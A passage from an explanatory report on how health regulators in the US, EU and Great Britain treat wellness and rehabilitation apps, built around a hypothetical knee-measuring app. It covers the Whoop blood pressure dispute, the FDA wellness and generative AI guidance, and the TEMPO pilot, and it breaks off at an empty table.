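NHS Digital's healthcare guidance warns that a high-performing model is not necessarily safe, because it can score well overall while missing rare conditions that hardly appear in its data. The guidance also advises asking for clear evidence when a maker claims it can monitor a product's safe operation without involving the organisation that uses it. Makers who sell apps directly to patients are in effect making that claim.

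### The danger of paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) wrote that the aircraft's safety case "was riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers." He considered it essentially a paperwork exercise.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues, in Hawkins's summary, that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. They also often write the safety case after the design is finished, too late to affect it, and producing the document becomes the goal. A knee app's maker could easily make all three mistakes by citing an average error of 7 degrees in healthy students, describing the alert inbox as "escalation", and filing the document a week before launch.

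Leveson also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The higher rates are weak evidence that safety cases cause accidents, because dangerous industries have more reason to adopt them.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject the idea that teams only ever write them at the end of development, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. To counter this bias, Hawkins proposes that after writing each layer of the argument, developers look for ways it could be false and record what they find. People who did not write the case then review it, since they may know of contrary evidence or notice unstated assumptions.

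This is a sensible reply, but Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified pump and does not test whether it makes real products safer. Independent review can also fail. Haddon-Cave found that the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, shared responsibility for the failure.

Reviewers are more likely to find problems if they can test the product and delay its release. For the knee app, they could film a patient in a long skirt with the phone on a bed, report a swollen calf late on a Saturday night, and time how long it takes someone to call.

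## Which products count as medical devices

The maker of the knee app can move it in or out of medical device law by changing what it claims the app is for, even if the camera and the measuring software stay the same. Suppose the maker is choosing between three descriptions:

- **Fitness:** "See how deeply you bend your knees when you exercise, and improve your general mobility."
- **Monitoring recovery:** "Measure how far your knee bends after a knee replacement, and follow your recovery."
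- **Deciding treatment:** "Measure your knee after a knee replacement, and find out whether to progress, repeat or stop."

In all three versions, the phone films the leg, finds the joints and calculates 85 degrees. The table gives each version's most likely legal status in early December 2026.

| Claim | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
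| Monitoring recovery | Device, class I or II; the FDA might not enforce the rules | Device, probably class IIa, though a maker could argue for class I | Device, probably class I |
| Deciding treatment | Device, probably class II | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, class I or IIa |

Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The US classes are the least certain entries, because the FDA classifies devices by type and would first have to decide which existing type the app resembles.

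### Intended use in US law

Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. Read literally, the last part could cover ordinary exercise equipment such as dumbbells. In December 2016 Congress excluded software that is intended to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or condition.

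The fitness version of the knee app fits this exclusion. *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, points out that the exclusion covers only software. Companies that make physical wellness products depend instead on enforcement discretion, which the FDA can withdraw without a change in the law.

The FDA can infer a product's intended use from the maker's statements, the product's design and how the maker distributes it, so the maker cannot settle the question with a disclaimer. If the "fitness" app asked for the date of the user's operation, drew a target line at 90 degrees and was sold in orthopaedic clinics, the FDA could reasonably conclude that the maker meant it for surgical patients.

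### The Whoop dispute

Whoop sells a screenless wristband for tracking sleep and training. In May 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the user calibrates the band once with an ordinary arm cuff. Software then estimates blood pressure from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep, and shows an upper and a lower figure each morning.

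Whoop had FDA clearance for its heart-recording feature but not for this one, which the company regarded as wellness software. The FDA disagreed at two meetings in May, and on 14 July it sent Whoop a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025).

The FDA's main argument was that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker says about it. The agency had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosis. It also pointed to the Whoop feature's green, yellow and orange gauge, which indicated a target range, and to the company's website, which advertised "medical-grade" insights. The FDA concluded that Whoop's disclaimers did not outweigh this, and cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

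The FDA added that the feature would not qualify as a wellness product anyway, because estimating blood pressure is not low-risk. Someone with hypertension might get falsely low readings at home and feel reassured. If a doctor then correctly measured a high pressure, the patient and doctor might both attribute it to white coat hypertension, a rise caused by being in a clinic. This would delay treatment for a disease that often has no symptoms.

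Whoop's chief executive, Will Ahmed, called the letter "regulatory overreach" and noted that wellness products may already report heart rate and breathing, according to Fitt Insider's *WHOOP, FDA Clash Over Wellness Wearables* (2025). In August the company refused to disable the blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger also called the agency's approach aggressive in *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025). They noted that less than a month before the letter, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, had told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

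The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026 with a three-sentence letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). The agency cited its new guidance on wellness products and unspecified changes that Whoop had made to the product and its labelling. It said it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified". The FDA did not concede that the original version was a wellness product, and it limited the decision to this one feature in its current form. Whoop could still fairly call the outcome a win, since it kept the feature on sale throughout.

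### The wellness guidance of January 2026

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) guidance came out on 6 January and replaced the 2019 version. Under it, the FDA does not intend to check whether a low-risk general wellness product is a device or, if it is, whether it meets the device rules. To qualify, a product must be intended only for general wellness and present a low risk to users and other people.

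A manufacturer can make two kinds of wellness claim. The first concerns general health, such as fitness, sleep or stress, and does not mention disease. The second links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease. This link must be well accepted and stated in cautious terms, such as "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes.

A product is not low-risk if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without specific controls. The FDA also advises makers to consider whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type. These criteria mostly concern physical injury from the product. For an app that only films the user, the main danger is wrong information, which the guidance addresses by limiting what the product can claim and display.

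The most important change concerns sensors that estimate bodily measurements such as blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen level without piercing the skin. The FDA may treat these as wellness products if the maker intends the readings solely for wellness and several further conditions hold:

- The product is not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
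- Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide a specific clinical action.
- It does not show values that resemble those used in clinics unless the maker has validated them.

One of the FDA's examples, a wristband similar to Whoop's product, assesses activity and recovery and reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, using a light sensor for the last two. The FDA classes it as a low-risk wellness product as long as the blood pressure values are validated and no claim implies medical use. Six months earlier, the agency had told Whoop that estimating blood pressure was not a low-risk function, although the danger of a falsely normal reading was the same then.

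Validation should reduce that danger, but the FDA guidance is vague about how much is enough. It gives the maker's own testing and peer-reviewed clinical literature as examples of suitable evidence, but does not set a maximum error or a minimum number of participants, or require testing in people with high blood pressure. Whoop told customers that it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings. The number of sessions does not measure accuracy, and a model trained mostly on people with normal blood pressure could perform badly for people with abnormal blood pressure.

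Buyers may also find it hard to compare products, because a product loses wellness status if its maker claims clinical accuracy or equivalence to a medical device. A maker that wants to keep that status must validate a clinical-looking number but cannot advertise it as clinically accurate.

The FDA also excludes from the wellness category products that refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, give treatment guidance, or issue alerts that recommend a specific clinical action. A wellness product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help when a reading is outside the range suited to wellness use, but it must not call the reading abnormal or name a condition. A wristband that estimated a dangerously high blood pressure could display the number and suggest a check-up, but it would lose its wellness status if it told the user that the reading was dangerous and needed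 urgent care. Apple's hypertension notification does not show a blood pressure reading, but it needed FDA clearance because it names a disease.

A safe unsupervised knee app would ask about a swollen calf and send the patient to urgent care if a clot seemed possible. Under these limits, that alert would make the app a medical device. A maker that wanted to avoid device regulation would therefore have an incentive to leave the alert out, even though surgical patients might use the app.

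The guidance helps to classify the first two descriptions of the app. The FDA lists improving "general mobility" as a wellness claim, but restoring a function impaired by disease is not one. "Recovery" could fall into either category. The FDA treats it as a wellness topic alongside sleep, activity and stress, where it presumably means recovery from exertion. Tracking recovery from a knee replacement is much closer to monitoring a medical condition. Whoop's band could therefore count as a medical device in the company's pilot with joint replacement patients, depending on what the company claims the readings are for. The FDA's closing letter would not cover that use.

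Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes the January documents as more flexible in places but not a wholesale revision. That seems right for most products, but the change was large for wristbands that estimate blood pressure. The FDA also cautions that wellness status does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

### Software that advises patients

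Congress also exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The exemption does not help an app that advises patients directly. The FDA explains it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system that measures the body.
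2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The exemption depends on a trained person who can reject bad advice. A physiotherapist who sees "progress to harder exercises" along with the guideline and the data behind it can notice that the software has ignored a swollen knee. A patient usually lacks the training to do this, even if she sees the same explanation. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers as a device. One of its examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose.

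The treatment version of the knee app fails the third and fourth conditions because it advises the patient. It also fails the first because it analyses video of the patient's knee, and the FDA counts any image as medical if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if the image was originally taken for another reason. Sending the same advice to a physiotherapist instead would not be enough to exempt the app, because it would still analyse the video. A program might qualify for the exemption if the physiotherapist typed in a goniometer reading and received a list of exercise options with the reasons for each.

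The FDA relaxed its position on software for professionals. Software that gives a professional only one recommendation does not strictly meet the third condition, but the agency will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that assigns people with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, for a professional to review. Flok Health's software makes similar decisions about back pain, but usually without professional review, so this policy would not cover it in the United States.

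Even when patient software counts as a device, another FDA policy, such as the one on mobile medical apps, may exempt it from enforcement. This is the main uncertainty about the monitoring version of the knee app, which shows a measurement but gives no advice on it. The FDA considered a wider exception in a draft of its decision support guidance. According to the National Law Review, the draft included a category of device software on which the agency would not enforce the rules. The final version of 2022 dropped that category and does not cover tools for patients and carers.

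### Medical purpose and Rule 11 in the EU

In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease, or monitoring or treating an injury or disability. Software for lifestyle and well-being is not a device. The main official interpretation is *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (MDCG 2019-11, revised June 2025), from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states. The guidance is not legally binding.

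Under this guidance, a product's status depends almost entirely on what the maker claims it does and hardly at all on how it works, according to the consultancy OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026). Risk is also treated differently than in the United States. Sano Labs' *Wellness App vs Medical Device Under EU MDR* quotes the guidance as saying that risk of harm does not determine whether software is a device. The maker of an app with a medical purpose therefore cannot avoid the law by showing that the app is harmless. Conversely, an app that guides healthy people through heavy squats could injure many of them and still not be a device.

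The maker first assesses, case by case, whether its own product is a medical device, according to *Software* from Fimea, the Finnish regulator. A notice in an app store does not by itself exempt a product from the rules. The German regulator, BfArM, stated in its *Guidance on Medical Apps*, written under the older EU directive, that it ignores "This is not a medical device" if the maker's instructions or advertising imply a medical purpose.

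Once software counts as a device, Rule 11 of the EU regulation usually decides its class:

- **Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment** is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.
- **Software that monitors physiological processes** is also in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
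- **All other software** is in class I.

The second part applies to software intended only for monitoring, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations*, which is based on the 2019 version of the guidance. Most monitoring software also provides information for decisions, so it falls under the first part.

Under this interpretation, the monitoring version of the knee app is probably in class IIa, because a patient or surgeon would use the angle to decide about exercise or further treatment. The maker could argue that the chart only motivates patients and belongs in class I. That argument is risky, because the case for calling the app monitoring gets weaker the less the angle matters to anyone's care.

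Specialists still disagree about which software can be in class I. OpenRegulatory's newsletter called the situation "a mess" in 2020–2022 and said it still is, although the revised guidance added a class I example. Both mymobility and moveUP adjust programmes automatically, but mymobility is in class I and moveUP is in class IIa.

For the treatment version, class IIa is the minimum. If the app advanced a patient too soon and her wound reopened, she might need surgery, which suggests class IIb. If it also judged whether a sore calf needed urgent care for a possible clot, a wrong answer could be fatal, and a literal reading of Rule 11 would put it in class III. RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* describes how the guidance applies the rule less strictly, by considering both how much the information matters to the decision and how serious the patient's condition is. moveUP's classification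 suggests that class IIa is achievable for software that sets exercises after joint surgery, but a maker that added a clot check could be less confident of that class.

The rules may change. The European Commission proposed reforms to the device regulation in December 2025, and the European Parliament's health committee has since kept most of the proposal and added changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Rule 11 applies as it stands until a reform becomes law.

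### Old and new rules in Great Britain

Great Britain still classifies devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on EU directives that the EU has since replaced. The MHRA regulates apps with a medical purpose as devices, but not health and fitness apps without one. Because the 2002 regulations have no equivalent of Rule 11, much of the software that would be class IIa in the EU is class I in Britain. Sword Thrive's two classes reflect this difference.

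The monitoring version of the knee app is therefore probably in class I, and the maker could largely self-declare that the app complies. But an outside body must check any measuring function in a class I device, and an app that reports a knee angle in degrees may well have such a function. The treatment version could also be in class I, unless the MHRA considered that it directly diagnosed a condition or monitored a vital process, which would put it in class IIa.

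British patients may also be using apps classified under EU rules. The government will accept CE-marked devices in Great Britain until June 2030 at the latest, according to the MHRA's *Medical devices regulations*, and is considering accepting them indefinitely. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says the CE mark is the main route to the British market for more than 90% of devices.

Britain's new rules on monitoring devices after release took effect in June 2025, but they did not change which products count as devices. The next reforms are draft regulations, described in the MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), that would update the classification rules so that scrutiny better matches risk. They would also restrict misleading claims and let the MHRA order companies to remove or change advertising that could mislead users or harm patients.

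These regulations are not yet in force. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* gives December 2026 as the expected adoption date and June 2027 as the start date, subject to Parliament's approval. DAC Beachcroft says general medical devices would get a three-year transition. According to Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform*, the draft closely follows the EU regulation, so both medical versions of the knee app would probably move to class IIa or higher.

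In September 2026 the government proposed amendments to its Health Bill that would support a future licensing system for devices (Healthcare Today, *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled*, 2026).

### The argument over the wellness boundary

Supporters of the US wellness category argue that it spares low-risk products needless expense. Going straight to market can make a large difference to a company's costs and launch date, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026). Orrick's *Will FDA's Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025) describes an industry shaken by the letter. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new decision support guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*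 (2026). Law firms that advise such companies have some interest in the subject, but the basic point about needless expense is sound.

The argument for exempting wellness products from medical device regulation is most convincing for the fitness version of the knee app. If the app overestimates the depth of a healthy person's squat by 7 degrees, their exercise log is slightly wrong. Requiring a clinical study to prevent that would be hard to justify. Wellness products also remain subject to other laws. For example, the FTC acted against Aura Labs over its claims for the Instant Blood Pressure app.

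Critics reply that people treat a wellness number as a medical one, and the FDA made the same argument in its 2025 letter to Whoop. The agency said some people were using Whoop's blood pressure feature to monitor hypertension, but it did not say how many or whether any had changed their treatment. No published study seems to have measured how often users of wellness blood pressure features treat the readings as medical.

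Indirect evidence favours the critics on blood pressure. The FDA quoted an article in which Whoop conceded that researchers know little about how blood pressure affects sleep or athletic performance. If so, the best-established reason to measure it is medical. The JAMA analysis of Apple's feature also showed that many people, including some under 30, have hypertension without knowing it, so a company can't easily sell a blood pressure feature only to people without the condition. Whoop's customers may be healthier than average, but some will still have hypertension.

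Disclaimers are unlikely to solve this. They had mixed effects in Denecke and Gabarron's chatbot study, though that is weak evidence about wristbands.

A wellness reading might lead someone to discover hypertension. A Whoop user who sees an unexpectedly high number can check it with the cuff used for calibration, and a false alarm would take a few minutes to rule out. But a falsely normal number gives the user no reason to check. Wellness readings are therefore safer for prompting a proper measurement than for replacing one. A study would have to follow users over time to learn whether the readings more often prompt proper measurements or replace them.

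The knee app has the same problem on a smaller scale. A patient two weeks after surgery could download the fitness version and compare its reading of 85 degrees with the 90 her surgeon asked for. If nothing in the maker's marketing or design pointed to surgical patients, the app would probably remain a fitness product in all three jurisdictions, and the maker would have no reason to include questions about her calf.

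## What regulators ask for before release

A medical device's class and type determine whether anyone outside the company examines it before patients use it. In the United States, some rehabilitation software reaches patients without any outside review.

### Exemption, 510(k) and De Novo

The FDA sorts devices into about 1,700 types, each with a class and its own rules. Most class I types and some class II types are exempt from premarket review. The maker of an exempt device registers with the FDA, lists the product, follows the quality rules and reports serious injuries, but does not submit evidence before it starts selling. Some companies advertise such products as "FDA-listed", which means only that they have registered with the FDA and listed the product.

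Three existing types cover parts of what the knee app does.

| Device type | Class | Premarket review | Part of the app it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goniometer (powered) | I, if it has no electrode leads or patient cables | Exempt | Showing the angle |
| Measuring exercise equipment for medical use | II | Exempt | Measuring and guiding exercise after surgery |
| Biofeedback device | II | Exempt only if prescribed, battery-powered, and meant for relaxation training and muscle re-education | Live feedback during a movement |

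A product can lose its exemption if its intended use differs from that of earlier devices of the type, or if it uses a fundamentally different technology. The regulations give lay use of a formerly professional device as an example of a different intended use. The knee app may lose its exemption on both grounds, because the patient measures herself and a phone camera with machine learning replaces the usual instrument. But the maker first decides whether the exemption applies, and the FDA may not review that decision until someone complains.

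A device that is not exempt usually needs a 510(k), a submission in which the maker argues that its product is substantially equivalent to a similar device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate. Bench tests are often enough. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company.

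In 2015 the FDA cleared VERA, a home exercise system from Reflexion Health, this way. VERA used a Microsoft Kinect depth camera to track patients while they did exercises that a therapist had prescribed. The developer of a knee app that only measured and coached could probably make a similar case. For an app that decides without a clinician when a patient is ready for harder exercises, there might be no predicate with the same intended use.

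The maker of a new kind of device with low or moderate risk can file a De Novo request. The FDA then weighs the device's benefits and risks directly, without comparing it to a predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and usually writes special controls, which are requirements that every later device of that type must meet. Later devices can use the 510(k) route, with the first device as their predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, but few home measurement tools are in that class.

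De Novo evidence can include patient outcomes. EaseVRx, a virtual reality headset programme for treating chronic low back pain at home, went through De Novo review in 2021. In its randomised trial of 179 people, 66% of the treatment group reported a drop in pain of more than 30%, compared with 41% of a control group that watched a two-dimensional programme. The maker had to measure pain because it claimed that the programme reduces pain, which is much harder to support than a claim only to measure a knee.

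### What Apple had to show

Apple's electrocardiogram (ECG) app for its watch, which anyone can use without a prescription, went through De Novo in 2018. The app records the heart's electrical activity from the wrist and looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Apple tested it on about 600 people. Among the recordings the app could classify, it identified 98.3% of those with atrial fibrillation and 99.6% of those with a normal rhythm. It could not classify 12.2% of recordings.

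The FDA's special controls for this type require clinical testing under the expected conditions of use, bench tests of the signal, software verification and clear labelling. They also require the study of lay users described earlier. Of the American rules mentioned so far, the study requirement comes closest to a requirement for unsupervised use. It covers interpretation and instruction as well as the measurement, but not whether users seek care.

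Apple's hypertension notification took the 510(k) route in 2025. Its predicate was Viz HCM, the hospital software mentioned earlier, which had gone through De Novo two years before. Viz HCM alerts clinicians, while Apple's feature alerts the wearer. The FDA accepted that the two were equivalent, based on evidence that included the two Apple studies described earlier.

The FDA judges a device against its maker's claims, which is why it was able to clear a feature that misses most people with hypertension. A buyer can infer very little about how often a tool is right from the fact that it is "FDA-cleared".

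### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

These routes assume that a maker can describe in advance what its software will do, but a chat assistant accepts anything a patient types and may answer the same question differently the next time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not draft or final guidance and does not propose policy changes. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

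The paper covers only software that already counts as a medical device. It would not cover the knee app as described so far, because pose estimation is not generative AI. Suppose the maker adds a language-model chat assistant that can access the patient's readings, answer her questions and change her exercises.

The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Independence ranges from giving information, through directing the user toward an action, to taking action with or without supervision. In examples from the FDA, reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising someone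 with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only provides information.

The FDA has not placed any knee app on these axes, but its descriptions suggest roughly these positions.

| Function | How independently it acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shows "85 degrees" | Gives information | Limited, unless she acts on the number |
| Tells her to start harder exercises | Directs action | Moderate, such as a setback or a reopened wound |
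| Changes her programme, and a physiotherapist checks the change | Acts under supervision | Moderate |
| Changes her programme, and nobody checks | Acts autonomously | Moderate |
| Tells her whether a sore calf needs urgent care | Directs action | Severe, because a missed clot can kill |

The calf question is riskier than the automatic change of exercises, even though the software does less on its own. A maker that worried only about autonomy would therefore focus on the exercise changes instead of the calf question.

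Several of the FDA's other points would raise the app's risk level. The agency is considering whether functions aimed at patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able than professionals to tell when an output is unreliable. Hall Render also notes the agency's concern about measurements that users cannot check, which would include the 85-degree measurement. Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive.

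A conversation can also drift from general information into treatment advice. A patient might ask whether swelling is normal at two weeks, then describe her own knee, then ask whether to skip tomorrow's session. Each reply looks like a small step, but by the third the assistant is directing her treatment. According to Innolitics, the FDA would assess such tools on the course a conversation could realistically take.

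For functions that decide whether someone needs more care, the FDA counts both missed referrals and unnecessary ones as errors. Missed referrals delay treatment, while unnecessary ones cause extra visits and anxiety and may lead people to stop believing the advice. OpenAI's consumer health tool made both kinds of error in the tests described earlier.

### Testing a chat assistant like a clinician

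The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach for generative AI. The maker would first run the product through a large set of prepared tests (benchmarking), then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. This resembles medical training, in which schools test a sample of a student's knowledge rather than every case she might meet, then supervise her with real patients.

Benchmarking would apply to the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and screen design. A good score for the underlying language model would not be enough, because one short instruction can greatly change how often a model gives advice before asking questions, as Hua and colleagues found.

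Innolitics lists ten areas that the tests might cover. Several match failures that researchers have already found in chat assistants:

- **Recognising danger:** how soon the assistant escalates as a case gets worse, and whether a user can talk it into reassurance.
- **Gathering information:** whether it asks follow-up questions or settles on a muscle strain too early.
- **Consistency:** whether it gives the same advice when a patient rephrases the question, which the models in the Oxford trial did not always do.
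- **Communication:** whether people who read poorly can follow the answer, and whether its tone makes them trust it too much.
- **Staying within limits:** whether a user can push it into subjects outside its intended use. Refusing too much also counts as a failure.

The other five are calibration, clinical knowledge, handling of numbers, performance across different groups of people, and the behavior of software that carries out multi-step tasks. The maker would set its tests and pass marks beforehand. The grader should be independent of both the maker and the model's developer, even if it is another language model.

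Clinical confirmation could take any of five forms:

1. Running the assistant on records of what real patients wrote.
2. Shadow deployment, in which it works alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output.
3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every product. That may be fine for software used by doctors, but the alternatives miss most of what goes wrong at home. The first two methods never show the answer to a patient, so they cannot test whether patients understand or follow it. An actor knows which symptoms belong to the case and may mention a swollen calf that a real patient would forget to report. Clinicians who judge transcripts, as in RecovryAI's study, see only what patients chose to type.

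In the Oxford trial, the largest measured losses came from the exchange between software and user. An assistant for unsupervised use therefore needs at least one study in which ordinary people type their own questions, decide what to do, and have their decisions checked. This could be a simulated-use study with a few hundred people, which would cost much less than a trial of patient outcomes but would be too small to measure rare errors.

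The FDA also asks what the passing standard should be when there is no single correct answer. The standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician. These could give quite different results for the knee app, because a panel with time to discuss a case might ask about clots every time, while a typical clinician on a busy afternoon might not. Neither standard would show whether the app is better than a leaflet for patients who would otherwise get only that.

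Most companies will build on another developer's language model, and may know little about how it was trained or when it will change. The FDA suggests that model developers could send it confidential files on their models, which device makers could refer to in their applications. Submitting a file would be voluntary and would not mean the model was approved for medical use. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose such details, so the idea may depend on device makers choosing suppliers that take part.

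### Arguments over the paper

Patients, health providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by the autumn, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The sharpest disagreement in the published reactions is over the FDA's question of whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitored the product more closely afterwards.

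Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through the FDA, strongly favours relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software in one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues while the product is in use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy's clients would save money under such a policy, but its point about changing software is a good one.

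Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps, she writes, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She also thinks the FDA has failed to explain how to write a specification of what the product should do when software has such varied outputs, even though makers normally derive their pass marks from that specification. Benchmarking and clinical confirmation seem to her like new names for verification and validation.

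Others want closer oversight. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring are still too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, including those not marketed for health. The discussion paper would not extend oversight to those chatbots because it does not change the definition of a device.

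Relying on monitoring after release is hardest to justify for unsupervised home use. In a hospital, a doctor who notices bad advice can report it. A patient at home who is wrongly told that her calf is fine may end up in an emergency department where nobody knows about the app, and the maker's logs will show only a conversation that ended normally. A lighter premarket test would be easier to defend if the maker first proved that it could find out about such cases.

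Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA did not say how much evidence each position on the axes would require, or how the positions relate to classes I, II and III. The law firm warned that formal policy could take months or years. The agency published an earlier discussion paper on AI in 2019, but key guidance followed only years later. It may move faster this time, since on 1 October it made draft guidance on generative AI one of its top priorities for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

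In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. The consultancy Innolitics cites an apparent exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to Innolitics, a language model handles the product's conversation with the patient while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. That may be why the government does not count it. The same design would suit the knee app, with the assistant asking about symptoms in plain language and fixed stop rules deciding what happens next.

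Many companies avoid FDA premarket review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in health are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI to its over-the-counter products in 2024 to give wellness recommendations and said the feature needed no premarket submission.

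### TEMPO and Medicare's ACCESS model

The FDA is already testing one version of early access in return for later data. Its TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) lets selected makers supply devices that the agency has not authorised for their intended use. The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a payment model run by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

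ACCESS began in July 2026 and is due to last ten years. Participating providers receive recurring payments that depend on whether patients' health measurably improves, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*. Medicare usually pays per service, which gives providers little reason to use software that replaces visits. ACCESS covers chronic musculoskeletal pain, behavioural health and two groups of heart, kidney and metabolic conditions. RevelAi Health (2026), a North Carolina company, announced in June that it had been selected for ACCESS to offer AI-enabled bone and joint care in all 50 states.

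ACCESS pays for care, while TEMPO relaxes device rules. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains what a maker can ask the agency not to enforce:

- the need for authorisation before release;
- the rules for investigational devices, which normally apply when researchers test an unauthorised device on people;
- federal rules on informed consent and on review by an ethics board;
- in some cases, parts of the quality system rules.

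The FDA decides case by case, including whether to waive consent and ethics rules. That waiver is the most surprising item, since patients will be using devices of unproven effectiveness while the maker collects data on them. Patients have a strong interest in knowing when the FDA grants it.

In return, a maker has to give evidence that the device is adequately safe and can reasonably be expected to provide a benefit. The FDA suggests that makers also propose performance goals, a statistical plan and a way to reduce risks to patients. They would report regularly, perhaps every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress. The FDA expects each participant eventually to apply for normal authorisation using the data it has collected. The agency can narrow or withdraw its discretion if safety problems appear, but it has not said how much evidence is enough or how long the arrangement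 can last, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO*.

TEMPO covers only devices used alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, and excludes those that could pose a serious risk. The discretion does not cover sales outside ACCESS. A knee app that patients downloaded and used alone could not qualify. The patient two weeks after surgery would also be ineligible, because the musculoskeletal area covers chronic pain. An app for long-standing knee arthritis might qualify if a physiotherapist supervised the treatment.

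Dexcom became the first participant in the FDA's digital device pilot on 22 July 2026, with a programme that combines glucose readings and AI-generated guidance. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

| Participant | What the device does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
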